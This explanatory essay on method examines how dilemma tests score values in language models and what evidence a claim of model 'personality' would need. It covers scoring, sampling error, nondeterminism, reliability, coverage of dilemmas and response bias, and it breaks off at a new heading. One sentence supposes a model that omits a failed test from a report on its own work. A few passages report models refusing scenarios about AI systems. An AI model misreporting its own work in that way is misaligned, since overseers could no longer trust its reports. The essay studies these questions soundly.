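# From Dilemma Tests to Claims of Personality in Language Models: The Evidence Required

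## What a dilemma test records and what a claim of personality adds

People ask chatbots built on large language models for advice about jobs, illness and family quarrels, where there is often no right answer, and researchers have started to study which considerations the replies favour. A common method is the dilemma test, a set of scenarios in which a model must favour one value or outcome over another. The researchers add up the choices and publish a profile, usually a score or a rank for each value. Profiles differ between models, and readers easily take them for descriptions of character. But psychologists set several conditions for using the word "personality", and a tally of choices alone cannot satisfy most of them.

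### From one choice to a profile

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) lists honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love as the values supporting disclosure, and self, independence and privacy as those supporting silence. The model under test receives the scenario and an instruction to reply only "Action 1" or "Action 2", but not the lists of values. If it picks disclosure, each value supporting disclosure gains a point and each value supporting silence loses one.

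Another language model, GPT-4, supplied those lists. It wrote the scenarios, invented a bad outcome for each action, named the people it would affect and attached values to them, and the researchers kept the 301 values that came up often enough. A point for honesty therefore means that the tested model chose an action GPT-4 had labelled with honesty. Different labels would turn the same answers into a different profile. The labelling prompt in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a newer study of everyday dilemmas, limits each option to its single dominant value. Under that rule, Emma's disclosure would count towards only one value on her list, such as honesty or courage.

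Chiu, Jiang and Choi built each model's profile by taking the number of times its choices selected a value, subtracting the number of times they neglected it, and dividing by a total so that common and rare values were comparable. On truthfulness, GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% and Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7%. If the total counts every appearance of the value, GPT-4-turbo sided with truthfulness about 55 times in 100 and Mixtral about 45 times in 100, a smaller difference than the opposite signs might suggest. Mixtral gave an answer in only 74.85% of the dilemmas, even after the researchers told it that it must choose, so its profile covers only about three quarters of them.

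A second scoring method treats each choice as a match between values. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system faces a risky option, and sorted the values at stake into 16 classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labelling, and human raters who checked 150 of the dilemmas rated the fit between value and action 4.25 out of 5 on average. Whenever a model chose an action, the values behind it scored a win over the values behind the alternative. The researchers used these wins to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as chess federations do for players, and ranked the values from 1 to 16. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ranks are easy to read, but they don't show how far apart the ratings are, so two values with almost equal ratings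 still get different ranks.

Nair and Wang object to plain counting because it gives every value on the winning side the same credit. A model might choose disclosure in Emma's case because of honesty alone, but counting would credit love equally. They instead use TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, which keeps a running estimate of each value's strength and of the uncertainty about it. Every value starts at 25. In their worked example, a model first faces a choice much like Emma's and picks honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy and compassion over privacy and independence. Honesty rises only to 25.013. The model then picks honesty, courage and integrity over compassion, empathy, sacrifice and consideration, and honesty rises to 29.465 while compassion falls to 20.561.

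TrueSkill's updates vary in size because it adds up the strengths on each side. Five values should nearly always beat two, so such a win carries almost no information, while three values beating four is a surprise and changes the estimates a good deal. This makes sense for teams of players, but it is doubtful for values, because the size of each team depends on how many labels GPT-4 happened to write down. Counting is biased, as is TrueSkill, the remedy, and both still depend on short, forced replies. Nair and Wang found that such replies yield profiles only weakly correlated with those from longer answers.

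### What a margin of error covers

Suppose a test contains 40 dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with loyalty, and a model takes the honest option in 28 of them, or 70%. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 0.072. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the 95% interval runs from 56% to 84%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so if the 40 dilemmas are a fair sample of some larger set, the model's lean towards honesty is probably not just the result of which dilemmas were drawn.

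The interval accounts only for that draw. The rate might move by 20 points if someone reworded the 40 dilemmas without changing their content, sent them to another company that hosts the same model, repeated the test in three months, or replaced dilemmas about colleagues with dilemmas about siblings. The formula would still give 14 points, because it contains only the rate and the number of dilemmas.

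Repeating the same dilemmas does not solve this problem. If the researcher put each of the 40 dilemmas to the model 25 times, the formula would give a margin of less than 3 points for the 1,000 answers. But the answers would still cover only 40 dilemmas, so the smaller margin would not show how the model handles a new one. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) lists the general form of this mistake, in which researchers analyse 1,000 outputs from one model as if 1,000 people had answered.

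Presenting each dilemma to the model more than once also shows how much chance affects its choices. A model that takes the honest option 70% of the time across 40 dilemmas may always take it in 28 of them and always take the loyal option in the other 12, in which case the details of the situation determine its choice. It may instead take the honest option about 70% of the time in every dilemma, in which case chance plays a large part. A researcher who presents each dilemma only once cannot distinguish between these cases.

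### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The chance element is there by design. At each step a language model computes a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting that engineers call temperature:

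P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model facing a dilemma gives the honest answer with a probability of 70% and the loyal answer with a probability of 30% at a temperature of 1. If the model's scores for the two answers stay the same, the probability of the honest answer rises to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the honest answer comes up every time. A test at temperature zero therefore records one point for honesty whether the two answers were nearly balanced or the honest one was certain. Users cannot always choose the temperature; *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let them set it.

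Even at a temperature of zero, where the software should always take the most probable token, repeats can differ. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts with two small, older models. About 24% of runs (independent answers to one prompt) with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct text. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the main finding of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which is that the load on a server varies, and with it the number of requests that the server processes together. The size of that batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out their reasoning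 before they answer, small rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead to quite different chains of thought.

It is less clear how much this matters for a forced choice, since two replies can differ in phrasing but agree on the action. Chiu, Jiang and Choi put 100 of their dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo five times. The model picked the first action in 45.6 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.02 between rounds, and they judged this variation tiny to negligible. That is true of the total, but a total can hold steady while single dilemmas flip in opposite directions. Four evenly balanced dilemmas would produce a standard deviation of 1 if the answers to the other 96 never changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect such flips. In its measurements, calculation noise hardly shifts a token's probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1, but shifts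 it appreciably between about 0.2 and 0.8. People who write dilemmas aim for close calls, so a good dilemma falls within that middle range.

Other differences come from what the researcher is testing. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the provider is the service through which the researcher reaches it. Often they are the same company, but when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other companies can host the model on their own machines with their own settings.

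A snapshot is a dated and supposedly fixed release, such as "GPT-4o (2024-08-06)", which Chiu, Wang and colleagues used for one of their comparisons. Plain "GPT-4o" is a product name that the developer can point to a newer version. GPT-4 in March may behave quite differently from GPT-4 in September, as Lin remarks, so evidence of consistency has to be gathered again for each new version. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, also lists unannounced updates and changes to the provider's software among the sources of variation. Its precautions would also suit a dilemma test. They include running the conditions under comparison on the same day, using a versioned release where the provider offers one, and repeating the work with a model whose weights are public.

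The system prompt is a block of instructions that whoever runs an application places before the user's message. Chatbot users seldom see it. It may be as short as "You are a helpful assistant" or run to many pages on tone and subjects to avoid. A researcher who reaches the model through a programming interface usually writes the system prompt or leaves it empty, and so may be testing something different from what the public uses. The entry for those 28 honest choices is complete only if it gives the snapshot, provider, system prompt, temperature and date.

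### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measurement by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats the measurement or uses an equivalent form of it. Validity is how well a score supports the interpretation people place on it.

Lin distinguishes three forms of reliability, all of which apply to the 40 dilemmas. Test–retest reliability is consistency across occasions, such as whether the model still takes the honest option in about 28 cases when someone repeats the whole test next month. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across equivalent versions, such as the same dilemmas in other words. Internal consistency is the extent to which the dilemmas measure the same tendency. If the honest choices all fall in dilemmas about money and the loyal ones in dilemmas about friends, a single honesty score hides two tendencies.

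An unreliable measurement also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from it. Lin imagines a thermometer that reads 98.6°F, then 103.2°F, then 95.1°F for one healthy person. No doctor could diagnose a fever with it. The observed correlation between a test and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the correlation can be at most about 0.63, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable and however strong the true relation is. Established questionnaires for people commonly have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90.

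High reliability does not show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same wrong reading every time, because it stops at the top of its scale. Similarly, a model's repeated answers can agree almost perfectly when the sampling temperature is set to zero, but Lin warns that this setting may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

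Validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Using the 70% to forecast the model's answers to more dilemmas of the same type requires evidence that such forecasts are accurate, while concluding that the model values honesty requires much more, starting with evidence that the honest option was not usually listed first. Psychologists disagree about what validity requires. Professional testing standards treat it as an argument supported by several kinds of evidence. Lin also cites a stricter view, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in what is being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. On that view, no amount of agreement among answers could by itself show that an honesty score measures honesty.

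### What the word "personality" adds

Psychology has no single definition of personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, drew on several standard accounts and found six characteristics by which psychologists commonly define personality traits:

- Internal origin. A trait is a hidden factor inside the person, with roots in that person's dispositions, and environment and experience influence it.
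- Stability over time. Traits change slowly if they change at all.
- Consistency across situations. A conscientious person is conscientious at work and at home, though it may show in different ways.
- Differences between individuals. A trait describes how people differ, so a tendency that everyone shares to the same degree does not distinguish anyone.
- Influence on behaviour. Traits help to cause what a person does, and an observer can use them to explain and predict it.
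- Usefulness as a summary. The word for the trait gives a fair short description of how the person behaves.

A profile from a dilemma test provides little evidence for the items on this list. One test on one day can't show whether the profile is stable. If every dilemma has the same format, the test covers a narrow range of situations, and it records no behaviour other than the choices. Profiles look strongest on differences between individuals, as with the ranks for care, but a difference between two profiles may still come from the provider or the wording. Zierahn and colleagues reviewed research on personality questionnaires, not dilemmas, and concluded that language models fully meet none of the six criteria.

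Between a tally and a personality there is room for more modest statements. Lin argues that stronger claims about a model inherit the burden of proof of weaker ones and add to it. For dilemma tests it helps to separate four claims, each of which goes further than the one before:

1. The model gave these answers on this test. On a stated date, a stated snapshot took the honest option in 28 of 40 dilemmas, with a stated provider and settings. This is a record of events, and it extends to no other prompt.

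2. The model answers this way under prompts of this kind. The claim now covers dilemmas that nobody has yet tried, as long as they resemble the tested ones. Another 40 conflicts between honesty and loyalty, in the same format and under the same settings, should produce a similar rate.

3. The model has a stable disposition. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under stated conditions, with no claim about its cause. It is stable if it persists from one occasion to the next and survives changes that ought not to matter, such as a rewording or a move to another provider hosting the same snapshot. The model would lean towards honesty in March and in September, and whether the dilemma arrived as a multiple-choice question or in the middle of a conversation.

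4. The model has a personality. A personality is a set of dispositions that is stable over time, recurs across situations, distinguishes one individual from another and predicts behaviour. The lean towards honesty would be one member of the set. Together the dispositions would tell this model apart from others, and someone who knew them could say in advance what it would do in tasks that look nothing like a dilemma test.

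## Choosing enough dilemmas of enough kinds

A claim about how a model answers a certain kind of prompt also covers dilemmas that nobody has tried, so it is only as good as the sample behind it. Many researchers start with a few cases that are famous among philosophers and psychologists, but these are a poor basis for a general claim. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander into the trolley's path.

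### Why famous dilemmas are not enough

Language models' training data almost certainly includes the trolley problem. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of earlier work, starts from a prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and never describes the scene, so a model must recall the story to answer sensibly. The replication adds a version that describes the tracks and the people on them, because the name alone may trigger a trained default without the model weighing the trade-off. Such a default is real behaviour, but it may be limited to this one well-known story.

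Questionnaires offer some evidence of how much models remember. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. When they masked the key word in each item, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time and the average model 39%. When they asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. A model could hit a target just by understanding the items, so the masked words are better evidence of memory, although models can guess some of them from context. Contamination (the presence of test material in the training data) looked strongest for two especially popular questionnaires, and famous dilemmas probably have the same problem.

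Even a dilemma that no model had memorised would sample only one conflict of values. The trolley problem tests whether a model would break a rule against killing to save more lives. If it pulls the lever, we can't infer whether it would break a confidence to protect a friend. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which criticises standard benchmarks for relying on traditional dilemmas, puts lobsters, sentient robots, a best friend or a worst enemy in the trolley's path. These variations change who gets hurt, but they don't test honesty or privacy.

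A model may also take a different stance from one dilemma to the next. In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen wrote six dilemmas, including one about a friend who is about to marry an embezzler and one about a guard whose sister brings a sick child to a quarantine fence. Each dilemma had a principled, a conformist and an avoidant option. Five open models answered every dilemma ten times, and none kept to one stance across all six.

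Some of that shifting may come from how the dilemmas are worded. In a dilemma about a collapsing bridge, the conformist option includes the remark that the migrant workers on it "shouldn't have been there anyway". A model that usually conforms might reject the option because of that remark, a problem that Hota and Jokinen acknowledge. With only one dilemma for each situation, nobody can tell whether a choice reflects the model or the story. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* grouped its dilemmas by type, which helps a little. Two models took the rule-following option in everyday cases, such as one about a wallet, but gave more mixed answers in high-stakes medical ones.

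### What a set of dilemmas has to vary

A tester who wants to generalise should deliberately vary six features: the values in conflict, the stakes, who is affected, the domain, the realism of the description, and whether the model gives advice or acts. Using many dilemmas does not guarantee that any of these features will vary.

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) put 90 dilemmas to ten small models, 15 in each of six categories: trolley cases, medicine, scarce resources, animals, choices between different kinds of being (such as a human and a robot), and interpersonal conflicts such as hostage negotiations. Nine of the ten models prioritized avoiding direct harm to a person over reducing total harm. This result is much broader than the trolley problem alone could provide, because it holds across several domains and kinds of victim. But all six categories are about harm, so the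 dilemmas would not support claims about privacy or loyalty.

*MOSAIC* (Coppolillo and Ferrara, 2026) collected 400 scenarios from four online games: 130 crashes of self-driving cars, 90 choices about who should receive a $100 donation, 120 conflicts between endangered species and human benefits, and 60 choices between embryos. The people and animals affected differ greatly from game to game. Within each game, though, the scenarios follow one template, so the 130 crashes are closer to 130 versions of one dilemma than to 130 kinds of dilemma.

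Realism and the model's role are easier to overlook. In the dilemma about Emma's health status, a model picks one of two numbered actions. A real Emma would be more likely to ask for help with a letter to her employer, and she wouldn't number her options. If the model had access to her email, it could also send the letter. A model that recommends candour to others might still leave a failed test out of a report on its own work, and a set of dilemmas that only ask for advice wouldn't reveal this.

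### From 3,307 values to 300,000 scenarios

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated their dilemmas automatically and on a far larger scale. They were mainly looking for gaps and contradictions in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, but they also compared the values that different models favoured.

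The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had extracted from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. These values form about 5.5 million possible pairs, and the researchers drew 150,000 of them at random, or just under 3%. For each pair, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3 wrote a user question that would force an assistant to trade one value off against the other. In one example, which sets task adherence against business optimisation, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

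Many of the first drafts were too neutral to push a model either way, so the researchers had each question rewritten twice, once with the user strongly favoring one of the two values and once with the user strongly favoring the other. This tripled the number of questions, and more than 410,000 remained after they removed refusals and incomplete texts. Refusals by the models writing the questions left serious biological and chemical risks underrepresented.

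The researchers estimated that about 300,000 of the scenarios were different enough to draw different behaviour from a model. That standard is fairly loose. In a pair of questions they give to illustrate the cut-off, both users have a young son and daughter, an offer to help run a start-up for 70 to 80 hours a week, and memories of an absent father.

Twelve models then answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote two rubrics, one per value, describing seven possible answering strategies. They ran from 0, for a reply extremely opposed to the value, to 6, for one extremely in favour of it. A model then matched every reply to a strategy on each rubric. If rᵢᵛ is the score of model i on value v, the disagreement over scenario x among a set of models M is the larger of two standard deviations (SD):

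D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD({rᵢᵛ : i ∈ M})

Suppose a scenario sets honesty against loyalty. If six models score 2 on honesty and the other six score 5, the standard deviation for honesty is 1.5. If all twelve score 3 on loyalty, the standard deviation for loyalty is 0, so D is 1.5. The researchers used 1.5 as their threshold for high disagreement because it guarantees that at least two models differ by three or more points.

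Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers thinned out similar scenarios and kept 43,960 to compare values. Claude 4 Opus named the values that each model expressed distinctively compared with the other eleven. Software sorted these values into 26 categories, and the researchers counted how often each model expressed values from each category.

In many categories, the counts differed by developer. Claude models more often showed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models tended towards efficiency and professional or technical excellence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 stood out for emotional depth and critical thinking. In other categories, such as business effectiveness, models varied widely even within one developer's range, and some models showed the value 4.5 times as often as others.

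### How far the counts describe character

These counts don't fully support the word "character" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Their filter kept scenarios on which the models disagreed, which helps find gaps in a spec but exaggerates the differences between models. Roughly three quarters of the 300,000 scenarios did not show substantial divergence. Even if every reported difference is real, a reader who sees only the disagreements could think that the models have little in common. The instruction to name distinctive values has a similar effect, since a value that all twelve models express equally strongly may not count for any of them.

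Claude models were also involved at nearly every stage. The list of values came from Claude conversations, Claude models wrote about two thirds of the scenarios, and Claude 4 Opus wrote the rubrics and named the values, including those of five Claude models. The scoring prompt labelled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it, which could have influenced the judge. This need not have favoured Claude, but another judge might have produced a different profile. In a separate part of the study, three models checked the same 5,000 replies against OpenAI's spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

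The number of answers per scenario matters too. The formula takes one score per model on each value, and the researchers report no repeated sampling. One unusual reply could push a scenario over the threshold by chance, and the disagreement might vanish on a second run. A single scenario from the set is therefore not good evidence of what a model would usually do.

But chance cannot easily explain the overall pattern. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet tended to show the same values on the same scenarios, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed little such overlap. Random errors would not line up by developer across tens of thousands of prompts, although a judge that could see the models' names might produce some of that alignment. The counts are fairly good evidence of how these twelve models differed on contested requests at the time. Rescoring the replies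 with the names hidden and with judges from other developers, and adding a random sample of unfiltered scenarios, would make that evidence much stronger.

### A test of attitudes to risk

Breadth also matters when measuring a model's attitude to risk, which seems much simpler than a ranking of values. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a Rethink Priorities study, measured how nine models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. It used the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model is equally likely to take either option. If the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, its average payout is 10, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion and one well above 10 indicates a taste for risk.

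To find this point, the researchers offered eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each, and fitted a curve to the choices. With x as the sure amount and β₀ and β₁ as fitted numbers, it has the form:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

The certainty equivalent is x = −β₀/β₁, the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model that always gambles when the sure amount is 9 and never when it is 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk neutral.

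On this one gamble, three recent models were almost perfectly stable. The standard deviation of the certainty equivalent over repeated runs was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.034 for Grok 4.6, compared with 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Swapping the order of the options changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of one at a time changed it by 1.46. Neither change affected the other three models. Because a larger spread means less stability, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable.

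The results changed when the researchers raised the stakes. They used gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times its average. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had certainty equivalents about 5% below the average payout at $10 and about 15% below it at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent went from 10% below the average to 24% below, so it treated a sure $7.6 million as equal to a gamble worth $10 million on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the average at $10 million.

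Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Even that result did not hold for another set of gambles in the same study, where Llama's certainty equivalent was about 15% below the average payout for an even chance of $8 or nothing, and about 38% below for an even chance of $400 or nothing.

The researchers next varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a human or another AI, again using a gamble with an average payout of 10. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. The table gives their certainty equivalents in tokens, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

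| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

When a model chose for a human, it was instructed to estimate what that person would prefer. The extra caution may therefore reflect a belief about people, who tend to be risk-averse, rather than the model's own attitude to risk.

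Giving the tokens a purpose also had an effect. In some prompts, they determined how many extra processor cores an AI would receive, or how strongly its future replies would be steered towards helpful behaviour. In others, they were worth $10 each to a human. Eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards caution.

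Thirteen realistic scenarios then replaced the tokens with stakes such as crop yields, medical treatment and an AI's freedom from human review. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one reply, it chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to risk-neutral in most scenarios, but strongly risk-averse when the money belonged to a teachers' pension fund. A tester who stopped after the first gamble would have called GPT-5.6 Sol risk-neutral and been wrong about pensions and very large sums.

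### Whether stable answers come from arithmetic

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models have become stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each gamble, meaning its average payout, and choose the higher one, rather than because they have acquired a settled attitude to risk. Rewording the question doesn't change the expected values, so a model that follows this procedure will give the same answer every time.

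The history of OpenAI's models is consistent with this. The certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6, while sensitivity to the format mostly fell. Earlier models also came closer to neutrality when they saw the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

The researchers then compared the written reasoning of older and newer models from seven families, using two other models as judges without telling them which model had written each reply. The older models more often chose against the expected value because of details in the story, not because they couldn't calculate it. Apart from GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3, every model stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which it chose against it. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that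 ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Other results from the study show that the hypothesis is incomplete. Answers were also stable in some scenarios where models stayed far from the expected value, provided the prompt stated the consequence of a bad outcome, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Rewording moved these answers by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios that did not state the consequence. The researchers now tentatively think that answers are stable whenever one rule clearly governs the choice, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value. The high-stakes gambles support the same conclusion. Those prompts gave the expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it, yet the newest ones still moved away from it as the sums grew. The researchers also note that a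 model's written reasoning may differ from whatever actually produced its choice.

A habit of calculating could still count as a stable disposition, because the term implies nothing about causes. But it would be a disposition to do arithmetic when a prompt supplies the numbers. It can't be used to predict how a model would handle a conflict between a friend's secret and a colleague's right to know, because that conflict has no numbers to add up. A dilemma test that mentions five lives and one life may have the same weakness. A tester can check for it by including versions of the conflict without figures.

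### A coverage grid and a held-back set

A coverage grid lets testers see the gaps in a test before they run it. They list the levels of each feature and count the dilemmas at each level. The example below describes an imaginary test of 40 dilemmas, and testers can replace its levels and counts with their own.

| Feature | Number of dilemmas at each level |
|---|---|
| Values in conflict | Honesty against loyalty 40, honesty against kindness 0, privacy against safety 0 |
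| Stakes | Minor 29, serious 11, life-changing 0 |
| Who is affected | The user 22, one other person 18, a group 0, an AI system 0 |
| Domain | Work 24, family and friends 16, health 0, money 0, public life 0 |
| Realism | Short summary 40, detailed account 0, message in a user's own words 0 |
| Role of the model | Recommends an action 40, carries out an action 0 |

The tester can either write dilemmas for the empty cells in the grid or narrow the claim to the cells the test covers. Without new dilemmas, a 70% rate of honest choices would describe only recommendations about work, family and friends, given in response to short summaries with nothing life-changing at stake.

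Even when each level has enough dilemmas, some combinations of levels can be missing. If all 11 serious dilemmas are about work, an apparent difference between minor and serious cases might really be a difference between work and family. The tester can solve this with matched pairs, writing the same conflict twice and changing only the stakes, just as Mikaelson and colleagues changed only the recipient of the tokens. Filling every combination of the last five rows would take 360 dilemmas for a single pair of values, which is seldom practical. The number needed depends on how much the answers vary. The tester should also record refusals for each level. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 70% of the calls in the realistic scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about human affairs, so an average over its remaining answers would have given more weight to the scenarios about human affairs. Mikaelson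 and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis.

To check whether a profile holds for new dilemmas, the tester needs some that were not used to build it, however well filled the grid is. A workable rule is to set aside, before running any model, one whole domain and a random quarter of the dilemmas in every other domain. The tester builds the profile from the rest and records the rates it predicts for the held-back dilemmas before running them. The random quarter tests whether the profile extends to new dilemmas in domains it already covers. The held-back domain is a harder test, because a model that favours honesty in dilemmas about work and home may not do so in dilemmas about health.

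Variants of one scenario have to stay on the same side of the split between the dilemmas used to build a profile and those held back to test it. Otherwise, the profile will get credit for predicting answers to questions nearly identical to those it was built from. In a set like that of Zhang and colleagues, this applies to the neutral question and its two biased versions, and also to the two overworked parents. A tester who selects dilemmas for disagreement should not apply that selection to the held-back ones, so that they represent the whole range. Keeping the text of the held-back dilemmas unpublished also helps, since later models may otherwise be trained on it.

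A profile adds information only if it predicts a model's choices better than the average of other models does. If most models choose honesty about 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% will succeed for nearly any of them. A small held-back set can also reveal only large failures. If a model chooses honesty in 70% of 40 dilemmas, its rate on 20 new ones could fall anywhere from about 45% to 95% because of chance in which dilemmas are drawn. If the tester revises the profile after seeing the results, the revised profile would need to be tested on new dilemmas.

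## Separating a preference from a habit of answering

A profile can predict the held-back dilemmas well without measuring values. Suppose the honest option comes first in most of the dilemmas, and a model tends to pick whatever comes first. The profile will show a lean towards honesty, and the lean will reappear if the test is repeated or new dilemmas are laid out in the same way. Psychologists call a tendency to pick one label, position or end of a scale regardless of the question a response bias. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, or agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in human surveys.

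### A moral profile made by option order

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in a published set of driving dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which spare different people. They repeated Takemoto's original study on a small Llama 2 model and got nearly the same profile, including tendencies to spare older people, men and people of high status. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) in almost every valid answer, and nearly every preference in its profile reversed.

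A model that always picks the second option, (B), should show no preferences if each kind of person is equally likely to appear in either option. Takemoto's program did not balance the positions. Options that counted in favour of the old came first 6,385 times and second 2,071 times, and for men the figures were 6,249 and 2,126. A model that always chose the second option would therefore appear to favour the young and women. For passengers against pedestrians the split was 24,831 to 0, so no analysis could have separated a preference from the effect of position.

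Oh and Demberg regenerated the dilemmas with balanced options. One version of OLMo, which picked "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 dilemmas, now showed preferences close to zero on many of the features. Larger models, including GPT-4, still showed some preferences, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. All these models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any test with unbalanced options.

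### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Questionnaire designers guard against response bias by asking about a trait in both directions. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this contrast as a formula for the answer of respondent i to item j:

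xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

- xᵢⱼ is the answer, for instance a number from 1 to 5.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, in this case 3.
- kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
- θᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale as the answers.
- bᵢ is the respondent's bias, positive for a pull towards the high end of the scale and negative for a pull towards the low end.
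- εᵢⱼ is the random noise in that one answer.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, the formula gives:

F = m + (θ − m) + b = θ + b

R = m − (θ − m) + b = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias and leaves 2θ − 2m. Adding them cancels the trait and leaves 2m + 2b. Half the difference therefore estimates the trait, measured from the midpoint, and half the sum estimates the bias:

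θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait is 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 1.0, a strong tendency to agree. The model would score 4.2 and look anxious on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, but it would look calm on one with only reverse-keyed items, where its 3.8 would be converted to 2.2.

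### How 56 models compare with 20,993 people

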